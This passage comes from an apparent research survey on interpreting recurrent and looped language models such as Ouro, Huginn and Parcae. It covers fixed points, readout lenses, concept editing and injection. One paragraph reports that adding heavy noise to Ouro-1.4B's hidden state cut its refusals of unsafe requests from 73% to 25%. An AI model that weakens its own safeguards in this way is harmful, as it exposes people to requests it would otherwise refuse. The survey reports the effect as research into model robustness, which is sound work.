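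This matters for WriteSAE because its 32 active entries add up to a matrix of rank at most 32, so they cannot exactly reconstruct a state that differs from the average in more than 32 dimensions. Young's results fit this limit. In layers 1 and 9, where one direction dominates the state, entries shaped like writes reconstructed it almost as well as unrestricted entries did. In layer 17, where the content is more spread out, their error was 1.75 times that of unrestricted entries.

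Low-rank heads can matter more than high-rank ones. Removing the low-rank heads from the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next cut its accuracy at finding a fact in a long text from 93.8% to 46.9%, while removing the high-rank heads cut it only to 90.6%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the high-rank heads store everything indiscriminately and fill up with noise. Their scores are all multiples of 1/32, though, so the smaller drop may come from a single question. In the Thinking version, removing the supposedly redundant high-rank heads cut accuracy from 90.6% to 62.5%.

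Other work suggests that retrieval often fails before the state is full. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name to look up, followed by a phone book. The models needed to store only one phone number, yet accuracy fell as the phone book got longer. Putting a marker word in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists.

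The cause was the gate Δ, which controls how strongly a token overwrites the state. Copying the gate values for the phone number's ten tokens from the marked run into the unmarked one raised accuracy almost to the marked level, and copying them the other way removed the benefit. Without the marker, a probe needed about ten layers before it could reliably tell from a token's residual stream that the token belonged to the right entry, and the gates took several more layers to respond. By then, many of the layers that needed to store the number had already processed it without writing it to their states, so a dictionary trained on those states cannot recover it.

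Boesch and Wee reached a similar conclusion with much smaller networks. Their networks could recall 32 pairs of symbols but scored 2.1%, about chance, when they had to retrieve one of four pairs after a stretch of distracting symbols. Training the same architecture on gradually longer gaps raised the score to 100%, but only seven of ten training runs succeeded. Neither study tests WriteSAE's entries, but both support its premise that individual writes are worth studying, because a few of them can decide the output.

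Studies have had mixed success reading the state's content with linear probes. Yarden and colleagues could recover the right profession from the flattened state in a version of the phone-book task that used 20 professions instead of numbers. Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, had less success with a two-layer DeltaNet variant that recalled 32 new pairs with 99.95% accuracy. Erasing the first layer's state reduced recall to chance or below, so the pairs had to pass through it. But linear probes could not reconstruct the stored values from what queries retrieved from the states, while a probe just before the output layer largely could. Choosing among 20 professions is easier than reconstructing a whole vector, and Larson warns that the failure does not prove the storage is nonlinear.

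*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) freezes a Mamba model, trains a second model to reconstruct the input text from the first model's final state, and checks which kinds of words are missing. This method doesn't require choosing a probe target in advance. However, the decoder is initialized from a pretrained language model, so it may correctly guess some words that the state did not keep. A correctly restored word is therefore weaker evidence about the state than a missing one, and neither shows which write to the state stored the word.

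## Does a looped transformer settle to a fixed point?

In a looped transformer, the state is the full set of token vectors, and the update is one pass through the looped block. Fixed-point analysis suits this model better in one respect than it suits a recurrent network whose input changes with every word. The looped transformer processes the same prompt on every pass, so its state may converge to a fixed point, if there is one.

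Several looped language models settle to a fixed point. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes such fixed points as stable representations that mark the completion of reasoning, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the models settle.

### Every layer has its own fixed point

A looped block of k layers computes

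S(X) = B_k(… B_2(B_1(X)))

where X holds the vectors of all tokens. Suppose the block has reached a fixed point, so that S(X) = X, and let Y = B_1(X) be the output of the first layer. Running the remaining layers on Y gives X, and running the first layer on X gives Y again. Y is therefore a fixed point of the same cycle started at layer 2. Blayney and colleagues repeat this argument for each layer in turn, which shows that every layer reaches a fixed point of its own.

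These points can all differ. Take two "layers" that act on a single number, B_1(x) = 0.5x + 4 and B_2(x) = x − 1, and start at 0:

| Loop | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 5.25 |
| Limit | 7 | 6 |

The settled state still changes between layers 6 and 7, but it follows the same path on every loop. The right test for settling therefore compares the state at a layer with the state at the same layer one loop earlier, because comparing neighbouring layers would suggest that the model never settles.

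Attention patterns then have to settle too. A head computes its scores as X M Xᵀ/√d, where M combines its query and key weights and is the same on every loop. If the layer's input changes by Δ from one loop to the next, the scores change by

(Δ M X_tᵀ + X_{t−1} M Δᵀ) / √d

Both terms contain Δ, so if the inputs stay bounded, the scores stop changing as Δ goes to zero, and so do the attention weights computed from them. The converse does not hold, because attention patterns can look alike from loop to loop while the state is still changing.

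### Which models settle?

Blayney and colleagues tested four models on 256 grade-school maths problems. They ran each model for 128 loops, treated the state at the last loop as an approximate fixed point, and measured how far each layer's earlier states were from it.

| Model | Typical loops in training | Prompt supplied at every loop | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | Yes | Yes |
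| Parcae 770M | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | No | No |

Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary Llama model that other researchers converted into a looped one. Parcae is a looped model designed for stable training. The distance is zero at loop 128 by definition, so the evidence is how it changes over the earlier loops. For three of the models it fell quickly and stayed low, while Ouro's state kept drifting. Most of that drift happens far beyond the four loops that Ouro normally runs.

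Ouro also shows why small steps are poor evidence of settling. Its change from one loop to the next became small as well. Suppose the step at loop r has length 1/r and always points the same way. At loop 128 the step is shorter than 0.01, yet the state has moved by 2.5 since loop 10, and that distance will grow without limit.

A functional test divides the models in the same way. Normally, when a token on its third loop attends to earlier tokens, it reads the keys and values from their third loop. If those tokens have settled, the keys and values from their last loop should work just as well. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which this substitution barely changed Huginn's accuracy on maths problems but made Ouro's collapse at four loops.

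They also found that training affects whether a model settles. They trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. When the training gradient passed through all five loops, the longer run raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25%. When it passed through only the last two loops, the increase was at most 2%.

Tokens in the same text settle after different numbers of loops. Huang and colleagues counted a Huginn token as settled once its vector changed by less than 2% per loop and stayed below that level. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between position and settling time was only 0.14. The training data for a probe on loop 8 may therefore include some tokens that have finished changing and others that have not.

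### Each loop resembles a whole transformer

Blayney and colleagues also studied how the layers' roles differ within a loop, separately from whether the state settles from one loop to the next. Their mixing score measures how widely a layer spreads its attention. For each position i after the first, they divide the entropy of the attention weights by log i, the maximum possible entropy, and then average the results. At the fourth token, equal attention to all four tokens scores 1, equal attention to two of them scores 0.5, and attention to only one scores 0.

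The score rises and falls across a loop, and the pattern repeats on the next loop. Some repetition is unavoidable because the loops share the same weights. More surprisingly, the pattern within a single loop often resembles the pattern across the full depth of an ordinary transformer. Blayney and colleagues correlated each loop's profile, together with any layers that run once before and after the loop, with the profile of a comparable ordinary model. The average correlation was 0.89 for retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro. Retrofitted Llama inherited its layers from the model it was compared with, so the Parcae and Ouro results are better evidence that looped training produces this pattern by itself.

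Other measurements support the same conclusion. Linear probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions usually worked best in the middle of a loop, while the logit lens improved towards the end. Ouro has no separate output layers, so each loop has to end with a state that can predict a token. Within Ouro's later loops, the logit lens first got worse and then recovered, which suggests that the early layers undo the previous loop's preparation for output.

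Huginn is the exception, with a correlation of −0.24. Ordinary transformers develop a few extremely large entries in the residual stream, which earlier work links to heads that put most of their attention on the first token. Huginn normalises the residual stream after every attention module and MLP, which probably stops such entries from forming. When Blayney and colleagues silenced the MLP that creates these entries in retrofitted Llama, the model's stages also stopped resembling those of an ordinary transformer. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because they tested a different model.

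In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) found a similar periodic pattern in 1.7-billion-parameter models. In models that loop four layers, the relative size of the attention modules' contributions followed a four-layer cycle. A periodic pattern can also arise without looping, because the contributions followed the same cycle in a model "grown" during training by repeatedly duplicating its middle layers, even though those layers were free to diverge afterwards.

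### Why the prompt has to come back

All three models that settled receive the prompt again on every loop. To explain why this helps, Blayney and colleagues use an equation from Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*:

x' = Ax + Be + R(x, e)

The matrix A carries the old state forward, B adds the embedded prompt e, and R contains everything nonlinear, including attention and the MLPs. Without R, the update is x' = Ax + Be, and each loop multiplies the difference between the state and a fixed point by A.

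Whether the state settles depends on the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue. If A halves every entry, the radius is 0.5 and an error shrinks 256-fold in eight loops. If A is the identity, an error never shrinks, and the state moves by Be on every loop, so it has no fixed point unless Be is zero.

The spectral radius describes only how errors behave in the long run. The matrix with rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5) also has a radius of 0.5, but it turns an error of (0, 1) into (5, 0.5) after one loop. After eight loops the error is still about 0.31, which is 80 times larger than the estimate from the radius alone (0.5⁸, or about 0.004).

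Without input injection, A is the identity. Injection through a learned matrix lets A shrink the old state, and Blayney and colleagues prove that standard random initialisation gives A a spectral radius below 1 in wide models. In trained models, they measured a radius of 0.48 for retrofitted Llama, 0.45 for retrofitted TinyLlama, 0.52 for retrofitted OLMo-2 and 0.24 for Huginn. But Prairie and colleagues found that the training runs that failed had learned a radius of 1 or more, so Parcae restricts A to values that keep it below 1.

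To isolate the effect, Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models in which A was a single number ρ, using at most 16 loops. When they ran the model with ρ = 0.25 for up to 128 loops, it kept the same stages and about the same perplexity. With ρ = 1, the state grew, the stages drifted and perplexity rose. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between Ouro and Huginn, because those two models differ in many other ways.

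### Where the linear account fails

The radius of 0.24 does not explain why Huginn settles. The equation assumes that the old state passes forward through a fixed matrix A, but Huginn and Ouro both normalise the residual stream. Normalisation divides the whole sum by its size, so how much of the old state remains depends on everything else in the sum.

Suppose each loop replaces the state x with 2x + e, rescaled to length 1, where e also has length 1. Then x = e is a stable fixed point, because 2e + e rescales to e and a small error perpendicular to e shrinks by a third on each loop. The linear account wrongly predicts that the state will explode, because it uses the spectral radius of 2 and ignores the rescaling.

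Even without this normalisation, the dropped term R can change whether the state settles. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) illustrates this with a state that is a single number. Each loop multiplies an error near the fixed point by a + R′, where a is the share of the old state carried forward and R′ is the slope of the nonlinear part. If a = 0.5 and R′ = 0.7, the error grows by 20% per loop even though the radius is 0.5. In the paper's small looped transformers, a minority of random initialisations did not settle within 20,000 loops, although the carried share was below 1 in all of them. A radius below 1 therefore suggests that the retrofitted models settle, but the measured distance to loop 128 is better evidence.

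Injection does not guarantee stability either. In randomly initialised 12-layer models, Blayney and colleagues found that every design without injection was unstable and that most designs with it settled. Designs with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers remained unstable even with injection. One unstable design looked stable by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. Its state kept growing until each loop's change was too small, relative to the state, to alter its direction noticeably.

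*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) gives a more general reason for supplying the prompt again. The update x' = 0.5x settles at 0 wherever it starts, while x' = 0.5x + e settles at 2e, which depends on the input e. Labovich proves that, for almost all weights, a loop without the prompt has only isolated fixed points, so the prompt can select one of them but cannot shift it gradually. If such a loop settles, the effect of a small change in the prompt fades exponentially. A carry loop such as Ouro that settled perfectly could therefore keep little detail about the prompt in its final state.

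When a looped transformer receives the prompt on every pass, a stable fixed point can vary smoothly with the input. Labovich found that normalising the state after each pass makes such points easier to reach. The best normalised models beat the best unnormalised ones by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. Stability, reachability and smooth dependence on the input are necessary but not sufficient, since some models that met these conditions still failed on harder problems. The theory is also local, so it does not establish whether a given starting state is close enough to reach the fixed point.

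A looped model can fail even when its state stays bounded. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed the normalisation between Ouro's loops. The accuracy of Ouro-2.6B at four loops on a true-or-false logic task fell from 64% to zero (guessing would give 50%), because the model no longer gave either valid answer. Yet the length of its state stayed within about a factor of two of its length after one loop. Small models trained without this normalisation did at least as well as those trained with it, so the damage came from changing the loop after training.

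### Orbits and other ways of not settling

Geiping and colleagues reported that some Huginn tokens orbit instead of settling, particularly on prompts that require numerical reasoning. Other tokens, which they called sliders, drift steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues measured how common both behaviours are by tracking each token's similarity to its final state over 128 loops and looking for regular oscillation or a steady trend. Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens on the maths problems failed to settle. The long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their examples raised the share to 0.14%, and 2.8% of problems with that prompt contained at least one such token.

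Blayney and colleagues chose their detection thresholds by eye, and the percentages change with those thresholds. Orbits were also rare by a different measure in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026), where only 0.08% of 2,585 Huginn token paths, or about two, wound through more than one full turn. Orbits could still matter even if they are rare on average, since an answer may depend on the few number tokens where they occur.

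The hidden state can also follow a curved path without circling. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a GPT-2-sized model with three separately looped groups of layers. Steps inside a group became small within 5 to 10 loops, while steps between groups stayed much larger. Successive steps differed in direction by roughly 50 to 60 degrees.

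They argue that a rule that stops the loop when steps become short can therefore stop too early. They prefer to stop when two successive steps are nearly the same, and this rule preserved quality at thresholds where the step-length rule lost it. The geometry may not fully explain this result, because at those angles the difference between two steps of equal length is 0.84 to 1 times that length, so the two rules measure similar quantities. Their rule also requires two small values in a row, which may account for some of the improvement.

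Oscillation is more prominent in small looped models built for puzzles. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) studies one model whose state flips back and forth as it nears a solution and another whose state spirals. If each loop multiplies the slowest oscillation by r, it takes about 7 loops to shrink to 1% of its original size at r = 0.5 and 44 at r = 0.9, and it delays the rest of the state from settling. Removing the oscillation once, close to the solution, made the flipping model settle sooner without changing its answer. Suppressing it throughout the run, before the answer had stabilised, made performance worse. The oscillation can therefore be part of the computation early in the run, even if it is no longer needed near the end.

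Equally accurate models can learn different behaviours. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained ten tiny networks to decide whether a signal was positive or negative. The networks differed only in their random initialisation, and all ten were 100% accurate. Kim then increased the evidence against one decision and tracked the fixed point for that decision. In five networks, the fixed point merged with a saddle and vanished, as the upper memory of the one-unit network did under a strong enough held input. In one network, it became unstable and the state kept moving within a bounded region. In another, it survived throughout. The other three networks had only one stable state to begin with.

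### A settled state may not hold the answer

Convergence makes a looped transformer easier to interpret. Once a token's state and the states of the earlier tokens it attends to have settled, later loops repeat the same attention patterns, so a researcher can study one loop in place of the rest. The researcher can also linearise the update around the fixed point, as neuroscientists do with recurrent networks. But neither step explains how the state reached the fixed point. Convergence also doesn't show that the loops compute anything useful, since even the update x' = 0.5x converges, taking every starting value to zero.

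The important computation may happen before the state settles. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* found that successful loops in its small puzzle-solving models shrink changes to the state in most directions but stretch them four- to fivefold in a few, where the computation takes place. A researcher who measures only the overall rate of convergence would miss those few directions.

Some models also stop long before they reach a fixed point. *Solve the Loop* (2026) treats a looped model as an unfinished search for one. If every loop multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most L, then after T loops at most Lᵀ of the original distance remains. With L = 0.9, four loops can leave 66% of it. In normal use, such a model never produces an output from its fixed point. For Ouro, even the assumption that the distance shrinks with every loop is false.

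Buehlmaier gives the clearest case of a model whose fixed point does not hold the answer. A small looped transformer learned, with a fixed number of loops, to copy information through several steps. Training made its fixed point more stable than at initialisation, but the model answered correctly only within a few loops of the number used in training. The answer was gone by the time the state settled, much as early answers faded in the state-tracking transformers described earlier, so a researcher who examined only the settled state would have missed it.

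## Can the intermediate loops of a looped transformer be read and edited?

A settled state may no longer hold the answer, so researchers also examine the loops before it. They read a loop by converting its state into scores for words, and they edit it by changing the state and running the remaining loops. How well this works depends largely on how developers trained the model's output layer and on whether the model receives the prompt again at every loop.

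### Three readouts

| Readout | Scores | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Norm(s) W | The state already has the form that the output matrix expects |
| Coda lens | Norm(C(Norm(s))) W | The state resembles those that the closing layers received in training |
| Jacobian lens | Norm(J s) W | The remaining layers act on the state in much the same way for every text |

Here s is the state, W is the output matrix, C stands for the layers that run once after the loop, and J is the average Jacobian from s to a later target state.

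Suppose the state has two numbers, which W turns into scores for "Rome" and "Paris", and the remaining layers rotate the state by 90 degrees. The logit lens reads "Rome" from the state (1, 0), although the model will output "Paris". The Jacobian lens includes the rotation and correctly gives "Paris". But if the layers rotate the state one way on half of all texts and the other way on the rest, the average Jacobian is zero. The lens then gives both cities a score of zero, even though the state determines the output on each text.

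The logit lens suits Ouro because its training includes predictions at intermediate loops (*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, 2026). Wang and Reid (2026) measured how much this matters in Ouro-2.6B in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. The lens's top token matched the token the model went on to write in 64 to 71% of cases at the end of a loop, but in 1 to 7% in the middle of a loop. Huginn's training scores only the output of its closing layers, but the number of loops varies, so the output layer indirectly shapes states at every depth. The logit lens matched Huginn's next token 15 to 25% of the time throughout the loops.

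Training the output layer at every loop still leaves the state's length unconstrained if the output layer normalises the state first, as it usually does. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, trained small looped models with a loss at every loop and no normalisation between loops. The final states reached average lengths of 39,207 and 56,051 in two model sizes, compared with 44 and 77 when the output layer used the unnormalised state. The extra length hardly affected predictions, but it makes the state harder to edit. A steering vector of length 10 can turn a state of length 44 by about 13 degrees, but a state of length 39,207 by only about a hundredth of a degree.

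### Looking for the steps of a sum

If a looped model works through a problem step by step, an intermediate result might become readable before the answer does. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for this in Huginn by giving it arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, telling it to answer immediately, and running 16 loops.

The logit lens and the coda lens gave conflicting results on the same states. These are some of the top tokens after two of the four looped layers:

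| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| Looped layer 1 | "5", "3", "1", "answer" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| Looped layer 4 | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

The closing layers receive only the output of looped layer 4, which probably explains why the coda lens works after that layer and fails after layer 1. It is harder to explain why the logit lens fails after layer 4. Lu and colleagues suggest that this state has an unusual form because it must serve both the closing layers and the next loop. But Wang and Reid, using chat prompts instead of sums, found that the logit lens gave the model's next token the highest probability after the same layer. The different prompts may explain some of the disagreement.

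Lu and colleagues then used each lens only where it worked. They selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If Huginn calculated 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, "6" should rise in the rankings before "7". Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer mostly ranked higher. The two swapped places around loop 6 in most examples, which might reflect some use of the intermediate result.

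Extra loops also improved accuracy only slightly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Huginn scored 3.1% with 4 loops and 4.9% with 32 under strict marking, and more loops brought no further gain. It scored 24.9% under the same marking when it wrote out its reasoning.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) seems to contradict this. Cui and Ye applied the coda lens after every loop on 260 multiple-choice questions and found that Huginn's leading answer often changed between loops. When the question was what starfish are, the leading answer was first "fish" and later "echinoderm". In 32% of runs, one option led for at least three loops before another overtook it and led through the final loop.

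In 72% of these switches, Huginn abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. The paper compares this with a chance rate of 25%, but its figures include only the three wrong options, so chance is 33%. The new choice was correct in only 52% of the switches. Runs with a switch were more accurate than runs without one, but this does not show that switching improved accuracy, since the two groups may have contained different questions.

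The two studies do not really conflict, because Cui and Ye tracked candidate answers, while Lu and colleagues looked for the intermediate results needed to reach an answer. A model can revise its answer over many loops without representing an intermediate result such as "6" in a form the output layer can read. A small example in BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a research-sprint project by von Busch (2026), fits this account. As Huginn computed 732 + 359, the coda lens's top choice for the third digit changed from 0 to 9 between loops 22 and 23. This shows that the later loops mattered, but not how the model did the addition.

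### What a failed reading can miss

Standard methods can miss a value that a state contains. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows this with a digit that appears in the question. Merin made ten copies of a maths problem that differed only in one digit, ran Ouro-1.4B on each, and subtracted the average of the ten states at the last prompt token from each state. Any remaining difference had to come from that digit. A probe on these differences identified the digit 92 to 97% of the time, including on kinds of problem it had not seen in training. A standard probe, which uses one ordinary state at a time, identified it only 15 to 23% of the time.

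The digit's effect is small compared with everything else that varies between questions, so a standard probe misses it. A lens is stricter, because it can detect the value only if the value also lies along the direction that the output matrix uses for that token. The negative result on Huginn is therefore good evidence that intermediate results are not present in word-like form, but weak evidence that they are absent.

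Successful probes can mislead too. In Merin's tests, every word or number that changed in the question left a trace at the last token, even when it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe for a + b might therefore succeed by combining traces of a and b, even if the model never added them.

To separate the two cases, Merin wrote word problems in pairs, with the answer a + b − c in one version and a − b − c in the other. A general mixture of the inputs would make the sum and the difference about equally readable in both versions. A calculated intermediate value should change with the operation. Merin examined Ouro's state just before it wrote the last digit, after removing what the inputs and the answer could explain:

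| Share of remaining variance explained | By a + b | By a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that add b | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Problems that subtract b | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The state follows the operation, but the signal is tiny. It could also arise if Ouro computed the answer first and the state reflected that answer with c added back. Replacing the a + b component with one from another problem gave the other problem's digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the component that held the answer. It is unclear whether Ouro uses the intermediate value.

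Looped models can have readable intermediate results. *Inside the Loop* (2026) describes a small looped model trained to follow a chain of links. In this model, each link becomes decodable a few layers after the one before it.

### When the loops agree and when they get worse

Olszowiec and colleagues ran the same five tests on eight looped models: the four Ouro models, LoopUS, Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo. They checked whether states settle, when the model's top choice becomes final, which loop predicts best, whether attention heads change roles, and how the model responds to noise.

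Olszowiec and colleagues found that a model's top prediction for an answer token usually became final very early. In six of the eight models, the top prediction was already final after the first loop for 76 to 89% of answer tokens. For LoopUS, the figure was 33% after one loop and 96% after two. For Huginn, it was also 33% after one loop, but took 8 to 11 of the model's 16 loops to reach 90%.

These averages cover every token in an answer, including many that are easy to predict, so a few important tokens could still change late, as the third digit did in von Busch's sum. The model's scores also keep changing after the top choice is final. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73 to 88% of the change in the output distribution came after that point. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, explain how scores can change this much without changing the answer.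 If "yes" rises from 5 to 9 and "no" from 3 to 7, both scores rise by 4 and "yes" still leads by 2.

More loops sometimes made predictions worse. Olszowiec and colleagues measured how well each loop predicted the next word of the prompt, where the correct word is known:

- Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B were best at loop 3 or 4. Both trained with four loops, and running six lowered the smaller model's accuracy on maths prompts from 60.5% to 58.0%.
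- The Ouro versions with extra training on reasoning were usually best at loop 1 or 2. On maths prompts, later loops in the smaller one spoiled 9.1% of initially correct predictions and repaired 7.0% of wrong ones.
- Huginn improved from 45.4% to 62.0%, with nearly all of the gain by loop 10, and did not get worse afterwards.

For 3 to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier loop predicted the right word but the last loop did not. A majority vote across loops never beat the best single loop, so researchers cannot easily recover these correct predictions.

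The attention heads, at least, were stable across loops. In the last looped layer of every model, a head's attention pattern differed less between loops than it did from the patterns of other heads. A researcher who works out what one of these heads does in one loop can therefore use that as a starting point for understanding the same head in other loops.

### Fitting a Jacobian lens through the loops

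Earlier work with the Jacobian lens on an ordinary transformer found a band of middle layers holding concepts the model could report and use. Wang and Reid tested whether such a band also forms in Ouro-2.6B and Huginn, and used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, for comparison.

Wang and Reid first unrolled each model into virtual layers and gave each virtual layer its own hook to save its output. Recording software normally attaches one hook to each physical layer. In Ouro, that hook runs four times and overwrites the saved value each time, leaving only the data from loop 4 and producing no error message. They also had to hold Huginn's random starting state constant, since otherwise every run would be a different computation.

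Next they averaged Jacobians over 1,000 passages of text. When they aimed the lens at Ouro's final state, as researchers do with an ordinary transformer, it returned little but punctuation for the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop recovered meaningful words from the same states.

One prompt referred to the currency of the country shaped like a boot without naming Italy. The lens returned words such as "boots" and "footwear" in Ouro's first loop and "Italy" from the second loop on. For an easier question about the city with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was already the top word at the end of loop 1. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of loop 2, but the full answer did not settle in the middle layers until loop 4. The model seemed to need more loops for harder questions, although these are single examples.

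Wang and Reid then tested whether the lens could carry "Italy" from loop 2 to loop 3. They could not recover the concept after mapping the loop-2 state forward with the average Jacobian, even though both loops contained it. Distance alone does not explain the loss, because "Italy" remained recoverable across a similar number of layers in Qwen. They conclude that Ouro converts each loop's result into a form close to output words, and that the next loop rebuilds the concept in its own form.

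Ouro is a carry loop, so information about the prompt must still cross the boundary. An average linear map fails there, but the model may carry the concept across nonlinearly.

Huginn behaved differently. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from loop 2 or 3 through the last of its 16 loops, but each lens worked only for the one or two loops before its target. With targets at only four loops, the uneven lens coverage made concepts falsely appear to build up over successive loops. When Wang and Reid fitted a lens for every loop, the rise became a plateau.

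"Tokyo" persists because Huginn keeps recomputing it. Removing the re-supplied prompt from loop 8 onward dropped the answer's rank from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to chance. The collapse alone is weak evidence, because this edit gives the model an input that never occurred in training. A more natural test replaced the prompt partway through the loops with one that differed by a single word. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when only the last few loops received the new prompt.

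### How long an edit lasts

Wang and Reid edited a concept by using the lens to find its direction in the state, then replacing that direction with another concept's. For example, replacing France with Japan in a question about a capital should change the answer from Paris to Tokyo. In Ouro, they edited loops 2 to 4, either together or one at a time. In Huginn, they edited the last three stretches of loops that their lenses could read. They also removed concepts to see whether the models still answered correctly.

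| | All stretches | Early stretch only | Last stretch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept swapped, answer changes as intended: Ouro | 38% | 21% | 25% |
| Concept swapped, answer changes as intended: Huginn | 13% | 3% | 13% |
| One direction removed, answer survives: Ouro | 71% | 100% | 76% |
| One direction removed, answer survives: Huginn | 61% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten directions removed, answer survives: Ouro | 0% | 14% | 0% |
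| Ten directions removed, answer survives: Huginn | 4% | 96% | 0% |

"Early" means loop 2 in Ouro and the second-to-last stretch in Huginn. The same swap worked in 42% of trials on Qwen. Huginn's success rate is low partly because the model is weak at the task. It answered 44% of the unedited questions correctly, compared with 66% for Ouro.

In Ouro, later loops often undid an edit to loop 2. In failed trials, the new answer typically reached rank 7 at the end of loop 2 but fell back to rank 44 by loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. An edit to loop 4 alone failed because the original answer was already well established. Wang and Reid conclude that edits to Ouro must cover every remaining loop. Their conclusion holds for the overall success rate but not for every kind of concept. For countries, editing loop 2 alone worked in 31 of 48 trials, and editing loops 2 to 4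 worked in 33. For months, the figures were 0 and 16.

In Huginn, editing the last stretch alone had the same effect as editing all three, probably because the re-supplied prompt undoes earlier edits.

The removal results also show that a narrow test can miss a loop's importance. Removing one direction from Ouro's second loop left every answer intact, but removing ten left only 14% intact. Removing ten random directions throughout left 88% intact.

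The noise tests by Olszowiec and colleagues also changed Ouro's safety behaviour before its language broke down. Noise with twice the norm of the state cut Ouro-1.4B's refusals of unsafe requests from 73% to 25%. Of 73 answers that changed, only 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it and 25 began reasoning without reaching an answer. The reasoning versions of Ouro instead became more likely to refuse.

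Ouro can recover from the removal of one concept but not from heavy noise, probably because removing one concept leaves information about the rest of the prompt in the state for later loops to use.

### Can the model name what a researcher injects?

Wang and Reid also tested whether the models could express an edited concept in words. In one test, they replaced a concept that the model had already computed and was about to output. In the other, they injected a concept unrelated to what the model was doing and asked it what it was thinking about.

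| | Own concept replaced: new one among top five answers | Unrelated concept injected: top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | None |
| Ouro-2.6B | 80% | 31% |
| Huginn | 98% (124 of 126) | 0 of 97 |

Huginn was the best at reporting a replacement for its own concept, but none of the 97 unrelated concepts reached its top 100 answers. Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its training, which applies the output layer at every loop, but they tested only one model of each type, so they cannot isolate that cause. Huginn also receives the prompt again at every loop, which may overwrite an injected concept before it can affect the answer.

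*Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) ran a similar test on several Ouro models, injecting concepts into one loop at a time. The models became better at identifying a concept only when it was injected into the final loop. Ouro's ability may therefore depend on the concept being close to the output, rather than on the model examining its own state over several loops.

Chen and colleagues also asked Ouro models to judge whether answers were safe or mathematically correct, and trained linear probes to make the same judgements from the models' internal states. As the number of loops rose from one to eight, the written judgements generally improved while the probes slowly got worse. The gap between them therefore narrowed partly because the internal information became harder to read with linear probes, though it may still be present in nonlinear form. Ouro was trained with four loops,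 so the results for five to eight loops may reflect conditions the models were not trained for.

### Learning an edit instead of choosing a direction

A researcher can also train the edit. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), Wu, Hu and Zhang inserted a learned linear map between loops and froze the rest of the model. They tested it on Ouro-2.6B with a puzzle in which a letter passes from person to person and the model must say who holds it after a given number of transfers. They first fine-tuned Ouro on puzzles with one to four transfers. The fine-tuned model solved none of 256 puzzles with eight transfers, but it solved 251 when the map was added before loops 2, 3 and 4.

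To find out how the map worked, Wu and colleagues copied only the attention patterns of 16 heads in loop 4 from the edited run into an unedited one. This produced 248 correct answers, while copying the values those heads retrieve produced none. The map therefore seems to work mainly by changing which parts of the prompt the model attends to. The experiment shows that a small edit can redirect a fixed loop. It is weaker evidence about what the released model does on its own, because the model was fine-tuned and the map was trained on eight-transfer puzzles.

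A concept can also be readable at the end of one loop but in the wrong form for the next. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a small model that must combine two facts through an unnamed link. After loop 1, the logit lens gave the correct link a probability of almost 1, yet the model failed on some new combinations. Replacing the state with the link's ordinary word embedding helped loop 2 use the link.

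### One dictionary or one for each loop?

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem of matching representations between loops. If a feature changes direction from one loop to the next, a shared dictionary needs several entries for it, just as it would for an input whose representation changes direction the longer it stays in a recurrent state. With a separate dictionary for each loop, each dictionary needs only one entry for the feature, but nothing links those entries to each other.

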